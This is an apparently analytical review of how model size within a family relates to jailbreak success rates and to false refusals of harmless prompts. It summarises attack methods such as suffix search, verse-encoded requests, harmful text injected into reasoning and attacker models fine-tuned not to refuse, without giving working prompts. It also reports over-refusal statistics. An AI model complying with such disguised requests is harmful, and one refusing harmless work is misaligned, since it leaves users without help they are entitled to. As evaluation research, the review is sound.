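When the search ran on each model, the attack success rate peaked at 14B in Qwen2.5, 9B in Qwen3.5 and 12B in Gemma 3. In Llama it rose with size up to 11B, the largest model tested. The paper gives no error bars. With 169 prompts, the standard error for a rate near 50% is about 4 points, so the peaks are too high to be sampling noise.

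They may still reflect the search more than the models. A direct search on Qwen2.5 32B reached an ASR of 26.4%, while prompts borrowed from the 14B model reached 48.4%. A second version of the search, which looks for prompts near the point where the model's behaviour changes, reached 64.6% when its prompts were carried over. The 32B model was thus easy to attack, but the direct search had missed the prompts that worked. The same happened with Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. For Qwen2.5, at least, much of the apparent robustness above 14B disappears when borrowed prompts are counted. The decline at the largest Gemma 3 size, 27B, holds up better, because no version of the search exceeded 43.7% there.

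Qwen2.5 14B may also be a special case, because Wu, Wang and colleagues compared their search methods on this model and a fine-tuned version of it wrote the original prompts. Their main judge received only the response, not the request, so it scored whether the text was unsafe rather than whether the model did what was asked.

The survey also tested the borrowed prompts on three tiers of Anthropic's Claude 4.5. In order of rising price, the ASR was 18.9% for Haiku, 16.1% for Sonnet and 13.7% for Opus. The second version of the search gave higher rates of 29.5%, 25.5% and 21.3% respectively. The differences between neighbouring tiers are within sampling error. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a lower rate than Flash, as in Pal's survey. The larger tiers of these proprietary models therefore did slightly better, but the attacks came from a search on a much weaker model, and the services may have filters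 that the researchers could not see.

### Distilled DeepSeek models

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran HarmBench on five DeepSeek models with 1.5B to 32B parameters. DeepSeek had made these by distillation, fine-tuning existing smaller models on text written by its large reasoning model, R1. Under GCG, the suffix search that HarmBench also used, the attack success rate (ASR) was 33.4% at 1.5B, 43.1% at 7B, 44.7% at 8B, 35.9% at 14B and 55.3% at 32B.

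Wu, Li and colleagues conclude that larger models in this series are more vulnerable. However, direct requests alone had ASRs of 34.4%, 40.9%, 41.6%, 41.6% and 40.0%, from the smallest model to the largest. GCG raised the ASR by no more than about 3 points in the three smallest models, lowered it at 14B, and raised it by 15 points at 32B. The published percentages correspond to 320 prompts, which gives a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the rise between the smallest and largest models is real. The evidence for a steady trend is less convincing because it depends heavily on one model.

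The effect of model size varied among other attacks on the same models. The success rate of PAIR, in which a second language model revises the prompt, rose steadily with size from 27.8% to 36.7%. The rate for human-written templates rose from 30.7% at 1.5B to 39.1% at 7B, then stayed within a few points of that. Rates for persuasion-based attacks ranged from 15.9% to 20.6%, with no consistent trend. A column labelled TAP exactly repeats the figures given elsewhere for a different attack, so the tables contain an error.

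These models had weak refusals even without a jailbreak. They complied with 40% of direct requests overall but almost never reproduced the copyrighted works that a quarter of HarmBench's text prompts ask for, so they complied with roughly half of the other prompts. A jailbreak has less to overcome in such a model, and its ASR may depend more on whether the model can produce a specific answer than on whether it refuses.

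### The same Llama models in three surveys

Three of the surveys include the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, which Meta released together in 2024. The surveys disagree about these two models, and differences between developers or generations cannot explain why.

| Survey | Test | ASR, 1B (%) | ASR, 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal | Direct requests | 16.0 | 10.6 |
| Pal | Jailbreak templates | 65.6 | 53.8 |
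| Wang and colleagues | Direct requests | 21.4 | 27.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Human-written templates | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | GCG | 42.9 | 60.0 |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | Prompts as first written | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | Search on each model | 31.4 | 44.6 |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | Prompts from Qwen2.5 14B | 43.9 | 21.5 |

The 3B model looks safer in three rows and less safe in five. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, such as those for direct requests in the second survey and for the unaltered prompts in the third. Even among the larger differences, the 3B model looks safer in some rows and less safe in others.

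### Which explanations hold up

Pal lists four possible reasons for the conflict with HarmBench: fixed templates instead of optimised attacks, much smaller models, a mixture of Llama generations, and different sampling settings. Pal tested none of them, but the other surveys partly test the first two.

Differences in the range of sizes tested may contribute to the disagreement, but they don't resolve it. HarmBench started at 7B, so it would have missed an effect limited to models below about that size. Such an effect would make ASR fall among the small models and level off above them. In Pal's data, however, the larger drop in Qwen2.5 comes after 7B, from 51.2% to 12.6%, and ASR shows no general fall with size among the models of up to 5B in the survey by Wang and colleagues.

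**Fixed or optimised attacks.** Larger models might resist prompts prepared in advance better than smaller ones do, but be no better at resisting a search run directly on them. *JailBound* comes closest to testing this, because it used both kinds of attack on the same models with the same judge. Its Llama result is consistent with this idea. The 1B model had the lowest attack success rate when the search ran on each model, and the highest when the prompts came from Qwen2.5 14B. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, the middle sizes were weakest against both kinds of attack.

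Results with other fixed prompts also count against the idea. The unaltered *JailBound* prompts had a higher ASR on each larger Llama model. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, human-written templates worked better on the 3B Llama than on the 1B, and in HarmBench such templates worked better on the larger models of the first Qwen generation. The choice of prompts can therefore reverse the ranking of sizes within a family, but the ranking cannot be predicted from the fact that an attack is fixed.

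Larger models may make better use of thorough safety training, but when a model's refusals are weak, extra ability may only make it more likely to comply. The distilled DeepSeek results fit this explanation, and comparisons between models of the same size confirm that post-training can greatly weaken refusals. In the first version of their survey, Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model complied with 27.1% of direct requests, compared with 8.6% for its Qwen2.5 counterpart. At 7B, the rates were 51.4% and 25.7%.

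A version of MiniCPM 2B given an extra stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers complied with 45.7% of direct requests, compared with 18.6% for the version without that stage.

These comparisons do not show that the strength of safety training changes the direction of the size effect. Testing that would require models of several sizes, each with weak and with strong safety training, and none of these surveys did this. Llama 3.2 also fits this idea poorly. It was among the more robust families in the survey by Wang and colleagues, but its average ASR still rose from 29.1% at 1B to 39.3% at 3B.

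**Differences in how the tests were run.** Human-written templates had an ASR of 65.6% on Llama 3.2 1B in Pal's survey and 7.4% in another, although both drew on the same public collection of templates. The two surveys nearly agree on Phi-3.5-mini, at 25.4% and 28.0%. Unclear responses can account for only part of the gap on Llama, since subtracting all of them still leaves Pal's figure at 40.9%. The rest could come from the choice of requests and templates, the judges, the compression of the weights or the sampling settings.

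Sampling is a plausible cause, because Phi-3.5-mini was the only locally run model in Pal's survey that always chose the most probable next token. But one model is weak evidence, and nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time on the same models. The unexplained gap on Llama 3.2 1B is larger than most of the differences between sizes in the surveys.

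## Attacks whose success depends on the target's abilities

Some jailbreaks work only if the target model can understand them. To comply with a disguised request, a model has to work out what it asks for, and then answer it rather than refuse. A larger model may follow an elaborate instruction that confuses a smaller one, and so do what the attacker wants, but it may also recognise and refuse a harmful request that the smaller one misses. Greater ability can therefore raise or lower the attack success rate (ASR), depending on the attack.

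An example with invented numbers shows how the ranking can flip. Suppose a small model understands half of the prompts in an elaborate attack and refuses 20% of those. Its ASR is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. A larger model from the same family understands 95% of the prompts and refuses half of those, so its ASR is 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%. The larger model looks less safe, even though it refuses a much larger share of the prompts it understands. Under a simpler attack that both models always understand, the same refusal rates give ASRs of 80% and 50%, and the larger model looks safer.

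*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) describes a capability threshold for attacks that require a model to interpret an altered request. A model below the threshold gives a harmless response only because it misreads the prompt. Above the threshold, the attack succeeds unless safety training covers that form of request. If only the largest members of a family had learned to refuse the altered form, the ASR would peak at the middle sizes. *JailBound* found such a peak in three families, but nobody has tested whether this is the reason.

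### Three attacks that worked better on larger models

*Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) tested an attack that asks a harmless question and implies the harmful request only through contrast. It compared a smaller and a larger model from each of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, along with a pair of OpenAI models. ASR was higher for the larger models, by an average of about 12, 8 and 10 points on three sets of 50 harmful requests. A response counted as harmful only if both GPT-4 and one of the researchers judged it so. With 50 requests, the difference between two models has a standard error of up to 10 points, so the rise in any one family is uncertain. The average over five pairs and three test sets is much less likely to be due to chance. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

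Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the rise to larger models' better instruction-following, since the attack works only if the model can work out the contrast. One of their defences told the model to identify the intent behind each request before answering. With this instruction, GPT-4o's ASR fell from between 58% and 86%, depending on the test set, to zero on all three. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from between 54% and 76% to at most 8%. This suggests that both models could recognise the attacker's aim but did not do so unprompted. The instruction may also have made them more likely to refuse requests in general, which cannot be determined from ASR alone.

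The second attack puts the request into verse. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models with 20 poems written by hand. They also used a language model to turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard benchmark into verse. The table gives results for five families, with the smaller or cheaper models first.

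| Models | ASR, 1,200 prompts in prose (%) | ASR, same prompts in verse (%) | ASR, 20 hand-written poems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 | 0.8, 2.2, 1.1 | 1.5, 3.7, 6.1 | 0, 5, 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 | 2.3, 2.1, 2.0 | 0.6, 9.7, 5.5 | 10, 45, 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 8.7, 7.8, 10.2 | 64.8, 65.8, 66.7 | 75, 90, 100 |
| gpt-oss 20B, 120B | 3.9, 0.8 | 23.3, 8.9 | 65, 50 |
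| Llama 4 Scout, Maverick | 11.5, 5.1 | 49.6, 43.4 | 70, 70 |

Bisconti and colleagues write that smaller models consistently refused more often than larger ones from the same provider. The GPT-5 and Claude results support this, and the differences on the 1,200 prompts converted to verse are too large to be sampling error. On the hand-written poems, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 differ by only two poems. But the Gemini models hardly differ on the converted prompts, and the larger gpt-oss and Llama 4 models did better than the smaller ones. The gpt-oss pair is informative because its sizes are public, although the 120B model was also one of the three judges. *JailBound* found the reverse order for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 under its borrowed prompts, so Haiku's advantage seems specific to verse.

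Bisconti and colleagues offer two explanations but did not test either. Small models may fail to decode the metaphors and so miss the harmful request, or they may refuse by default when a prompt is unusual. Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe responses to verse than to prose, which is consistent with both explanations. The judges labelled responses only as safe or unsafe, so a refusal counted the same as a harmless reply to a misunderstood poem. Testing harmless requests in verse would help distinguish the explanations, because a model that could not decode the poem would give an irrelevant answer, while one that refuses unusual prompts would refuse these too.

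The third attack targets reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked such models a harmless question but inserted a harmful request and a short jailbreak into the reasoning. They suggest that such text could reach a deployed model through web pages or code it reads while reasoning. They used HarmBench's 200 standard requests to test three families: DeepSeek's distilled models from 7B to 70B, and s1.1 and EXAONE Deep from 7B to 32B. In every family, the smallest model tested was the most robust.

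In this case, the small models did better partly because of better refusals and partly because they were the most likely to ignore the inserted text and answer the harmless question. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in tests without harmful content. Larger models were better at recognising an irrelevant passage when asked about it, but worse at returning to the question after a short irrelevant passage was inserted into their own reasoning. With such a passage inserted, the smallest distilled DeepSeek model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest on reasoning problems.

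When Yang and colleagues put nearly the same jailbreak in the user's message instead, the trend for the DeepSeek models reversed, and larger models were more robust. The models and the harmful requests were the same in both tests. How robustness changes with size within a family can therefore depend on where the attack appears in the text.

### The capability gap between attacker and target

Larger models should have their clearest advantage when the attacker is a weaker model trying to persuade them to comply. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 600 attacker-target pairs. It used 29 target models and four attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. Three of the attacks send single messages, and the fourth uses a conversation of several turns. The researchers first fine-tuned the attacking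 models so that they would not refuse to take part. Each attacker got up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and an attack on a request counted as successful if any attempt worked.

Attackers with higher scores on the MMLU-Pro exam succeeded more often. Targets with higher scores were harder to attack, and their ASR fell quickly once they outscored the strongest attacker. Panfilov and colleagues combine the two scores into a capability gap, using the logit, or log-odds, of each score:

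logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable, and zero means that the two are equal. For each target, the researchers took the best result each attacker achieved with any of the attacks and fitted a straight line:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

Here k sets how steeply success rises with the gap, and b sets the ASR when attacker and target have equal scores. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages.

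With Mistral Small 24B as the attacker, the fitted lines predict an ASR of 98% against Qwen2.5 7B and 90% against Qwen2.5 72B. The attacker scores 0.56, which has a logit of 0.24, and the 7B model scores 0.45, which has a logit of −0.20, so the gap is 0.44. The 7B model's line has k = 2.15 and b = 2.80, so logit(ASR) is 2.15 × 0.44 + 2.80, or about 3.75, which corresponds to 98%. The 72B model scores 0.63, so the gap is −0.29, and its own line gives 90%. The next table repeats the calculation for two Llama 3.1 models. The paper does not report any of these predictions, which are calculated from the published scores and fits.

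| Target | MMLU-Pro score | Gap | k | b | Predicted ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.44 | 2.15 | 2.80 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.63 | −0.29 | 2.05 | 2.83 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.45 | −0.43 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | −0.12 | 1.65 | 1.52 | 79 |

The larger Qwen model is harder to attack, as expected from the capability gap, but the larger Llama model is easier to attack even though the gap is less favourable to the attacker. The two Qwen models have almost the same fitted line, so the gap accounts for the difference between them. The Llama lines differ greatly in b, so the 70B model was easier to attack than the 8B at any given gap. Both predictions are imprecise because each is based on only 50 requests. The published fits also seem to cover only two of the four attacks.

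The same calculation for Llama 2 gives 9%, 8% and 12% at 7B, 13B and 70B. These figures change little with size, like HarmBench's averages for the family on standard requests, although the lines fit these models poorly. Panfilov and colleagues treat the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B as outliers because all four were far more robust than expected from their exam scores. They suggest heavy safety training as the reason, and note that Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests.

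Panfilov and colleagues also report a median line for the targets other than these four, with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. If −0.79 were the intercept in the formula above, equally matched attackers would succeed only 31% of the time. That seems inconsistent with the separate fits, where the median intercept for the same group is 1.23. More plausibly, −0.79 is the gap at which the ASR is 50%, which would make the intercept 1.37. In that case, the median line predicts that the ASR falls from 89% to 70% for the Qwen pair and from 92% to 76% for the Llama pair.

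Any single line with a positive k predicts that the more capable target is safer, which is the opposite of the result for Llama 3.1. The trend across all targets is strong, with exam scores explaining 83% of the variation in the highest ASR reached against each model once the four outliers are removed. But much of that trend comes from comparing models of different families and generations, so it may not hold within a family.

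The researchers represent human attackers by an exam score of 0.898 and use the median line to forecast that these attackers will succeed less often as models surpass them. The forecast assumes that exam scores will keep tracking how well models resist attacks. A newer result, from *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), suggests that factors besides exam scores also matter. One-shot persuasion without feedback from the target had an ASR of 0.42% against Claude Fable 5 but 7.63% against Fable 5.1.

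### Telling robustness from incapacity

A small model that gives a confused reply to a jailbreak has not refused it. In *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025), TinyLlama was the most vulnerable of the tested models to direct requests, yet it had a low ASR against an attack that hides the request in a visual puzzle. Its responses to that attack were mostly meaningless phrases unrelated to the prompt, which the scoring classed as harmless. Pal's survey had the opposite problem because its judge counted some of the small models' unclear replies as successful attacks.

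An attack can also fail when a model understands the request and tries to comply but cannot do the task. *Willing but Unable* (2026) isolates this cause by removing refusals from code-writing models. A 3B model still scored about 50 to 70 points below the larger ones on the same sensitive coding task.

Studies handle these failures in different ways:

| Scoring | What counts | How a confused reply scores |
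|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | A clear attempt to comply, even a faulty one | As resistance |
| StrongREJECT | Whether the model refuses, then how convincing and specific the answer is | Low, but separately from a refusal |
| Yang and colleagues | Harmful answer, refusal, or answer to the harmless question | No separate category |
| MLCommons | Whether the response treats the harm as acceptable, and whether it gives usable help | Usually as safe |

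Except for copyright requests, HarmBench's rule keeps most differences in models' ability to complete a task from affecting the results. Differences in their ability to understand a disguised request still matter, because a model that doesn't recognize the request won't attempt it. StrongREJECT's rubric, reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), records refusal and answer quality separately. If a study publishes both, readers can see whether a low score comes from refusals or from poor answers. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) used the two measures this way and found attacks that led to few refusals but low-quality answers. The paper predicts that such attacks will become more dangerous as models improve.

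The most direct measurement of the ability models lose when jailbroken comes from Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions, a proxy for harmful tasks, and checked whether the answers were still correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%, and even when jailbroken it outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks.

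Much of Haiku 4.5's loss came from the 19 jailbreaks that encode the text. With other jailbreaks, such as role-play, the loss was much smaller in the next model up, Sonnet 4, and stayed below 10% in the stronger models. Among recent Claude models, incapacity therefore offers little protection against jailbreaks in ordinary language, except perhaps in the smallest tier. Zhu and colleagues' method could also serve as a control in comparisons between models of different sizes. If a small model cannot answer ordinary questions inside a jailbreak, its low ASR under that jailbreak is weak evidence that it would refuse.

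Maple and colleagues lacked such a control when they tested eight recent open models for MLCommons, an industry consortium. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses by about 21 percentage points on average for the three smaller models. The published averages imply almost no change for the five larger ones, three of which gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. The researchers could not tell whether these three had recognised the jailbreaks or misunderstood them, or whether the judge had misclassified their responses. In a check against human labels, the judge had flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. The larger models appeared more resistant, but the eight models came from seven developers, so differences in safety training could also explain the result.

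## Size and false refusal on benchmarks of harmless prompts

In most of the model families tested on benchmarks of harmless prompts, larger models make fewer false refusals. There are clear exceptions, and some apparent effects of size come from how researchers chose the prompts.

### XSTest's hand-written prompts

The 250 harmless questions in XSTest fall into ten types of 25 each. Some contain a word that also has a harmful meaning, or a figure of speech such as "kill time". Others place a violent act in a harmless setting such as a video game, ask what a crime is, or ask for a fictional character's private details. Röttger and colleagues wrote the questions and labelled the responses by hand.

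Comparing refusals by question type helps to show what triggers them. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violent acts in harmless settings, but only 3 of the 25 that asked for public information about well-known people and places. Of the 16 questions GPT-4 fully refused, 13 asked for a fictional character's private details. Röttger and colleagues conclude that models overreact to particular words and phrases. If so, larger models should make fewer of these errors, since they are generally better at using context. The 2023 study couldn't test this because it included only one size from each family.

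### How OR-Bench makes its prompts

Cui and colleagues generated the prompts in OR-Bench automatically instead of writing them by hand. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as privacy, violence and deception. They then removed duplicates and had the same model rewrite each remaining prompt as five harmless ones that other models might still refuse. In one example they gave the model, a request for help breaking into a house becomes a question from someone who has lost their keys.

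Some of the rewritten prompts were still harmful, so three judges (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) checked each one. A prompt entered the benchmark if at least two judges classified it as safe. The judges sometimes rejected a harmless prompt because of a single alarming word, so Mistral 7B, which has little safety training, answered the rejected prompts. A rejected prompt still entered the benchmark if the judges classified its answer as safe. The full set has 80,000 prompts.

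This filter lets some harmful prompts through. In a check on 100 prompts, the judges accepted 96% of the harmless ones and 16% of the harmful ones. If 100 of every 1,000 rewritten prompts were harmful, the filter would accept 864 harmless prompts and 16 harmful ones, so 1.8% of the benchmark would be harmful. Cui and colleagues believe the real share is lower, but correctly refusing one of these harmful prompts still counts as a false refusal.

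Recent models refused few prompts in the full set, so Cui and colleagues also made a hard subset of roughly 1,000 prompts, sampled from those that at least three large models had refused.

### False refusal rates by family

The table gives false refusal rates for the families that OR-Bench tested at more than one size. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Cui and colleagues ran only some of the families on the full set.

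| Family | Sizes | Hard subset (%) | Full set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 7B, 13B, 70B | 87.4, 91.0, 96.0 | 16.5, 14.9, 13.9 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 8B, 70B | 69.3, 37.7 | 6.8, 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8B, 70B, 405B | 31.0, 3.0, 6.0 | – |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 9B, 27B | 80.0, 62.0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5 (2024) | 7B, 32B, 72B | 39.2, 50.7, 46.9 | 4.4, 7.6, 5.1 |
| Claude 3 (2024) | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 96.2, 94.4, 91.0 | 20.9, 20.8, 9.0 |
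| Mistral (2024) | Small, Medium, Large | 13.3, 13.9, 9.7 | 1.5, 2.6, 1.4 |

In Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Claude 3, the false refusal rate falls as models get larger. In Llama 3.1, it falls steeply from 8B to 70B, but the 405B model refused twice as many prompts as the 70B. Qwen 1.5 is the main exception. Its 32B model had the highest rate on both the full set and the hard subset, and its 72B model refused more than its 7B. Llama 2 is the only family whose trend reverses between the two sets, rising with size on the hard subset and falling on the full set.

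The false refusal rate on the hard subset differs more across Llama generations than across sizes within a generation. Among the smallest models in the table, it fell from 87.4% in Llama 2 to 69.3% in Llama 3 and 31.0% in Llama 3.1. Among the 70B models, it fell from 96.0% to 37.7% and then 3.0%. The largest gap between two sizes of the same generation is about 32 points, in Llama 3.

In both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the 70B model also refused fewer of OR-Bench's harmful prompts than the 8B model did, so a higher refusal threshold may explain part of the 70B models' lower false refusal rates.

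### Why Llama 2's trend reverses

Cui and colleagues name six models whose refusals determined which prompts were eligible for the hard subset: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most were the largest models in their families. This puts large models at a disadvantage, because the prompts were selected partly on the basis of their mistaken refusals.

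Suppose a large and a small model each refuse 150 of 1,000 harmless prompts, with 100 prompts refused by both. Each model would have a false refusal rate of 15%. If a researcher kept only the 150 prompts that the large model refused, the large model's rate would rise to 100% and the small model's to 67%. Under OR-Bench's rule, no single model can admit a prompt alone, but the rule has the same kind of effect.

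The published rates suggest that Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the most influence of the six models on which prompts entered the hard subset. They refused 96.0%, 91.0% and 88.0% of it, while the other three refused between 12.7% and 46.9%. Even if no two of the top three answered the same prompt, at least 75% of the subset was refused by all three. Their refusals alone were therefore enough to admit most of the prompts, and the distortion should be greatest in their families.

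The Llama 2 results fit this explanation. On the full set, which Cui and colleagues did not filter by refusals, the false refusal rate falls from 16.5% at 7B to 13.9% at 70B. They suggest that the way they built the hard subset may explain the reversal. The same effect could explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro refused slightly more of the hard subset than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash, which refused 84.2%.

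Claude 3 Opus had the lowest refusal rate in its family even on prompts chosen partly on the basis of its own refusals, and its rate was clearly lower than the rest of the family's on the full set. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 were not among the six models used to choose those prompts, so their refusals did not affect the selection. Qwen 1.5 shows much the same pattern on both sets, so selection cannot be the main reason it is an exception.

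On the full set, Cui and colleagues detected refusals by searching for keywords, whereas they used GPT-4 on the hard subset. Their keyword list includes "It's important to note", which can also introduce a helpful answer. When they compared the two methods on samples from two models, the refusal rates differed by 1.2 and 2.4 points. Llama 2's whole decline on the full set is only 2.6 points, so a small change in how its larger models begin their answers could produce much of it.

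A later audit of open models suggests that the judging method can affect measured rates more than this. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) also ran OR-Bench, with a language model as the judge. They found a false refusal rate of 10.4% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 16.5% in the original study, and 0.9% for Qwen 1.5 7B, compared with 4.4%. Their rate for Llama 3 8B was higher than the original, at 11.1% compared with 6.8%. The two studies also ran the models differently, so the judge may not be the only cause of these differences. A comparison of model sizes should therefore take all its figures from one study.

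### False refusals in ordinary classification tasks

XSTest and OR-Bench contain prompts that resemble harmful requests. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured false refusals in ordinary classification tasks instead. They told 16 open models to adopt a persona defined by gender, race, religion or disability, and then to do one of three tasks: judge whether one sentence follows from another, rate how polite a text is, or rate how offensive it is.

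The 15 personas and nine ways of phrasing the instructions made too many combinations to try on every text, so the researchers drew ten at random for each. This gave between 30,000 and 50,000 prompts per task. Refusals were rare in the logic task, averaging 1.4% across the models. The table shows results for the other two tasks in the model families with several sizes.

| Family | Sizes | False refusal, politeness (%) | False refusal, offensiveness (%) |
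|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B | 30.1, 35.7 | 76.5, 87.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 0.1, 0.0 | 1.9, 0.1 |
| Gemma | 2B, 7B | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.7, 7.7, 2.0 | 2.2, 13.2, 3.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 7B, 32B | 0.0, 11.9 | 0.4, 17.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B, 32B | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.0 |

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that false refusal depends more on the choice of model than on its scale. In the offensiveness task, the largest gap between two sizes of one family is 17 points, in Qwen 1.5. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are nearly the same size, differ by 53 points. The effect of size also differed between families. The larger model refused more in Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 but less in Llama 3.2, and the middle size refused most in Gemma 2.

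Two of these results agree with OR-Bench. In both studies, Qwen 1.5 32B refused more than the 7B, and Gemma 2 9B refused more than the 27B. The studies used unrelated prompts, so these differences probably come from the models rather than from one benchmark. Small differences in post-training within a family might explain them, but neither study tested this.

The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI". Some of the responses they counted came from models that said they could not play the persona because they had no personal opinions, which is a different error from mistaking a harmless request for a harmful one. This error may matter most for Qwen 1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B, which refused almost nothing in the offensiveness task when the prompt contained no persona. Llama 2 13B still refused about 75% of those prompts.

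Experiments on refusal training help explain why the developer's choices can outweigh size. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training examples that state a refusal with examples that give only the reason for it. The reason-only examples produced fewer false refusals, with about the same safety on harmful requests. This result held for models of 2 and 3 billion parameters and for two models of about 70 billion, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

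### OverBench and newer families

A fixed benchmark may miss the prompts that a new model wrongly refuses. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (Pu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces OverBench, which generates prompts separately for each of 25 models. The models include the Gemma 3 family, from 1B to 27B, and the Qwen3 family, from 0.6B to 32B.

For each target model, the researchers recorded which of 30,000 existing prompts it refused, trained a small classifier to predict those refusals, and identified the words that contributed most to its predictions. GPT-4o mini wrote new, harmless prompts around these words, and the researchers kept those that the classifier predicted the target would refuse. Pooling the prompts for all 25 models gave 450,000. The published false refusal rates come from running the models themselves, not from the classifier's predictions.

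False refusals fell with size among the Llama models, from 1B to 70B, but rose with size in the Gemma and Qwen families. Models of the same version tended to have similar rates regardless of size. Gemma had the highest rates of any family, and the two 70B Llama models had the lowest.

OverBench's full pool has less of the selection problem that affects OR-Bench's hard subset, because it includes prompts aimed at the weaknesses of small models as well as large ones. But its Llama and Qwen trends may also reflect differences between versions, since the Llama models come from versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, and the Qwen group combines Qwen3 with the much older first generation. The rise in refusals with size among the Gemma models is the cleanest comparison, because all four belong to Gemma 3. On OR-Bench, the trend in Gemma 2 was the opposite, with the 27B model refusing less than the 9B. The effect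 of size can therefore change between generations from the same developer, or between benchmarks, and these two results are not enough to tell which happened here.

OverBench also has a hard subset of 30,000 prompts that at least five of the 25 models refused. Eight of the models are Qwen models, and Pu and colleagues found that members of a family often react to the same words. A prompt could therefore enter the subset because of refusals by Qwen models alone, whereas refusals by all four Gemma models would not be enough. This affects comparisons between families more than comparisons of size within one.

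### Saturated benchmarks and harder ones

Current models refuse so few XSTest questions that the benchmark can hardly distinguish them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models on several public benchmarks in August 2026. The models refused between one and seven of XSTest's 250 harmless questions (0.4% to 2.8%). On two other older sets, OKTest and CoCoNot, no model refused more than 1.7%.

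When refusal rates are this low, even a large relative difference between two sizes is hard to detect. If a small model refuses seven questions and a large one refuses one, the gap of 2.4 points is only about twice its standard error. Most pairs of models are closer than that. Models that tie on XSTest can both handle simple questions with alarming words, but they may still differ on harder ones. Some models may also have been trained on the questions, because the benchmark has been public since 2023.

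Adding more prompts of the same difficulty reduces sampling error but does not remove the problem. Al Hasan and Biswas tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5, none of which refused more than two questions on XSTest. On OR-Bench's harmless prompts, the false refusal rate was 0.80% at 7B, 0.17% at 32B and 0.32% at 72B. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so these differences are too large to be chance. But all three rates are below 1.8%, the share of harmful prompts that the filter might have let through, so some of the refusals could be correct. The 32B model may have the best judgement of the three, or it may have answered more of the prompts that deserved a refusal.

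Harder benchmarks still separate models. In Jordan's test, refusal rates ranged from 6.2% to 32.8% on OR-Bench's hard subset and from 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built FalseReject by having one language model write prompts that look harmful and another judge whether they were. They kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test group refused it, and human annotators then checked the final test set of about 1,100 prompts. A fixed group of models refused an average of 40.5% of prompts on FalseReject, compared with 12.1% on XSTest and 6.2% on OR-Bench.

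The human check reduces the number of harmful prompts in the benchmark, but choosing prompts by refusals brings back the selection effect. If only the larger members of a family are used to choose the prompts, the benchmark will again make those members look worse. Researchers could avoid this by using refusals from models in other families, or by giving equal weight to refusals from every model size in the comparison.

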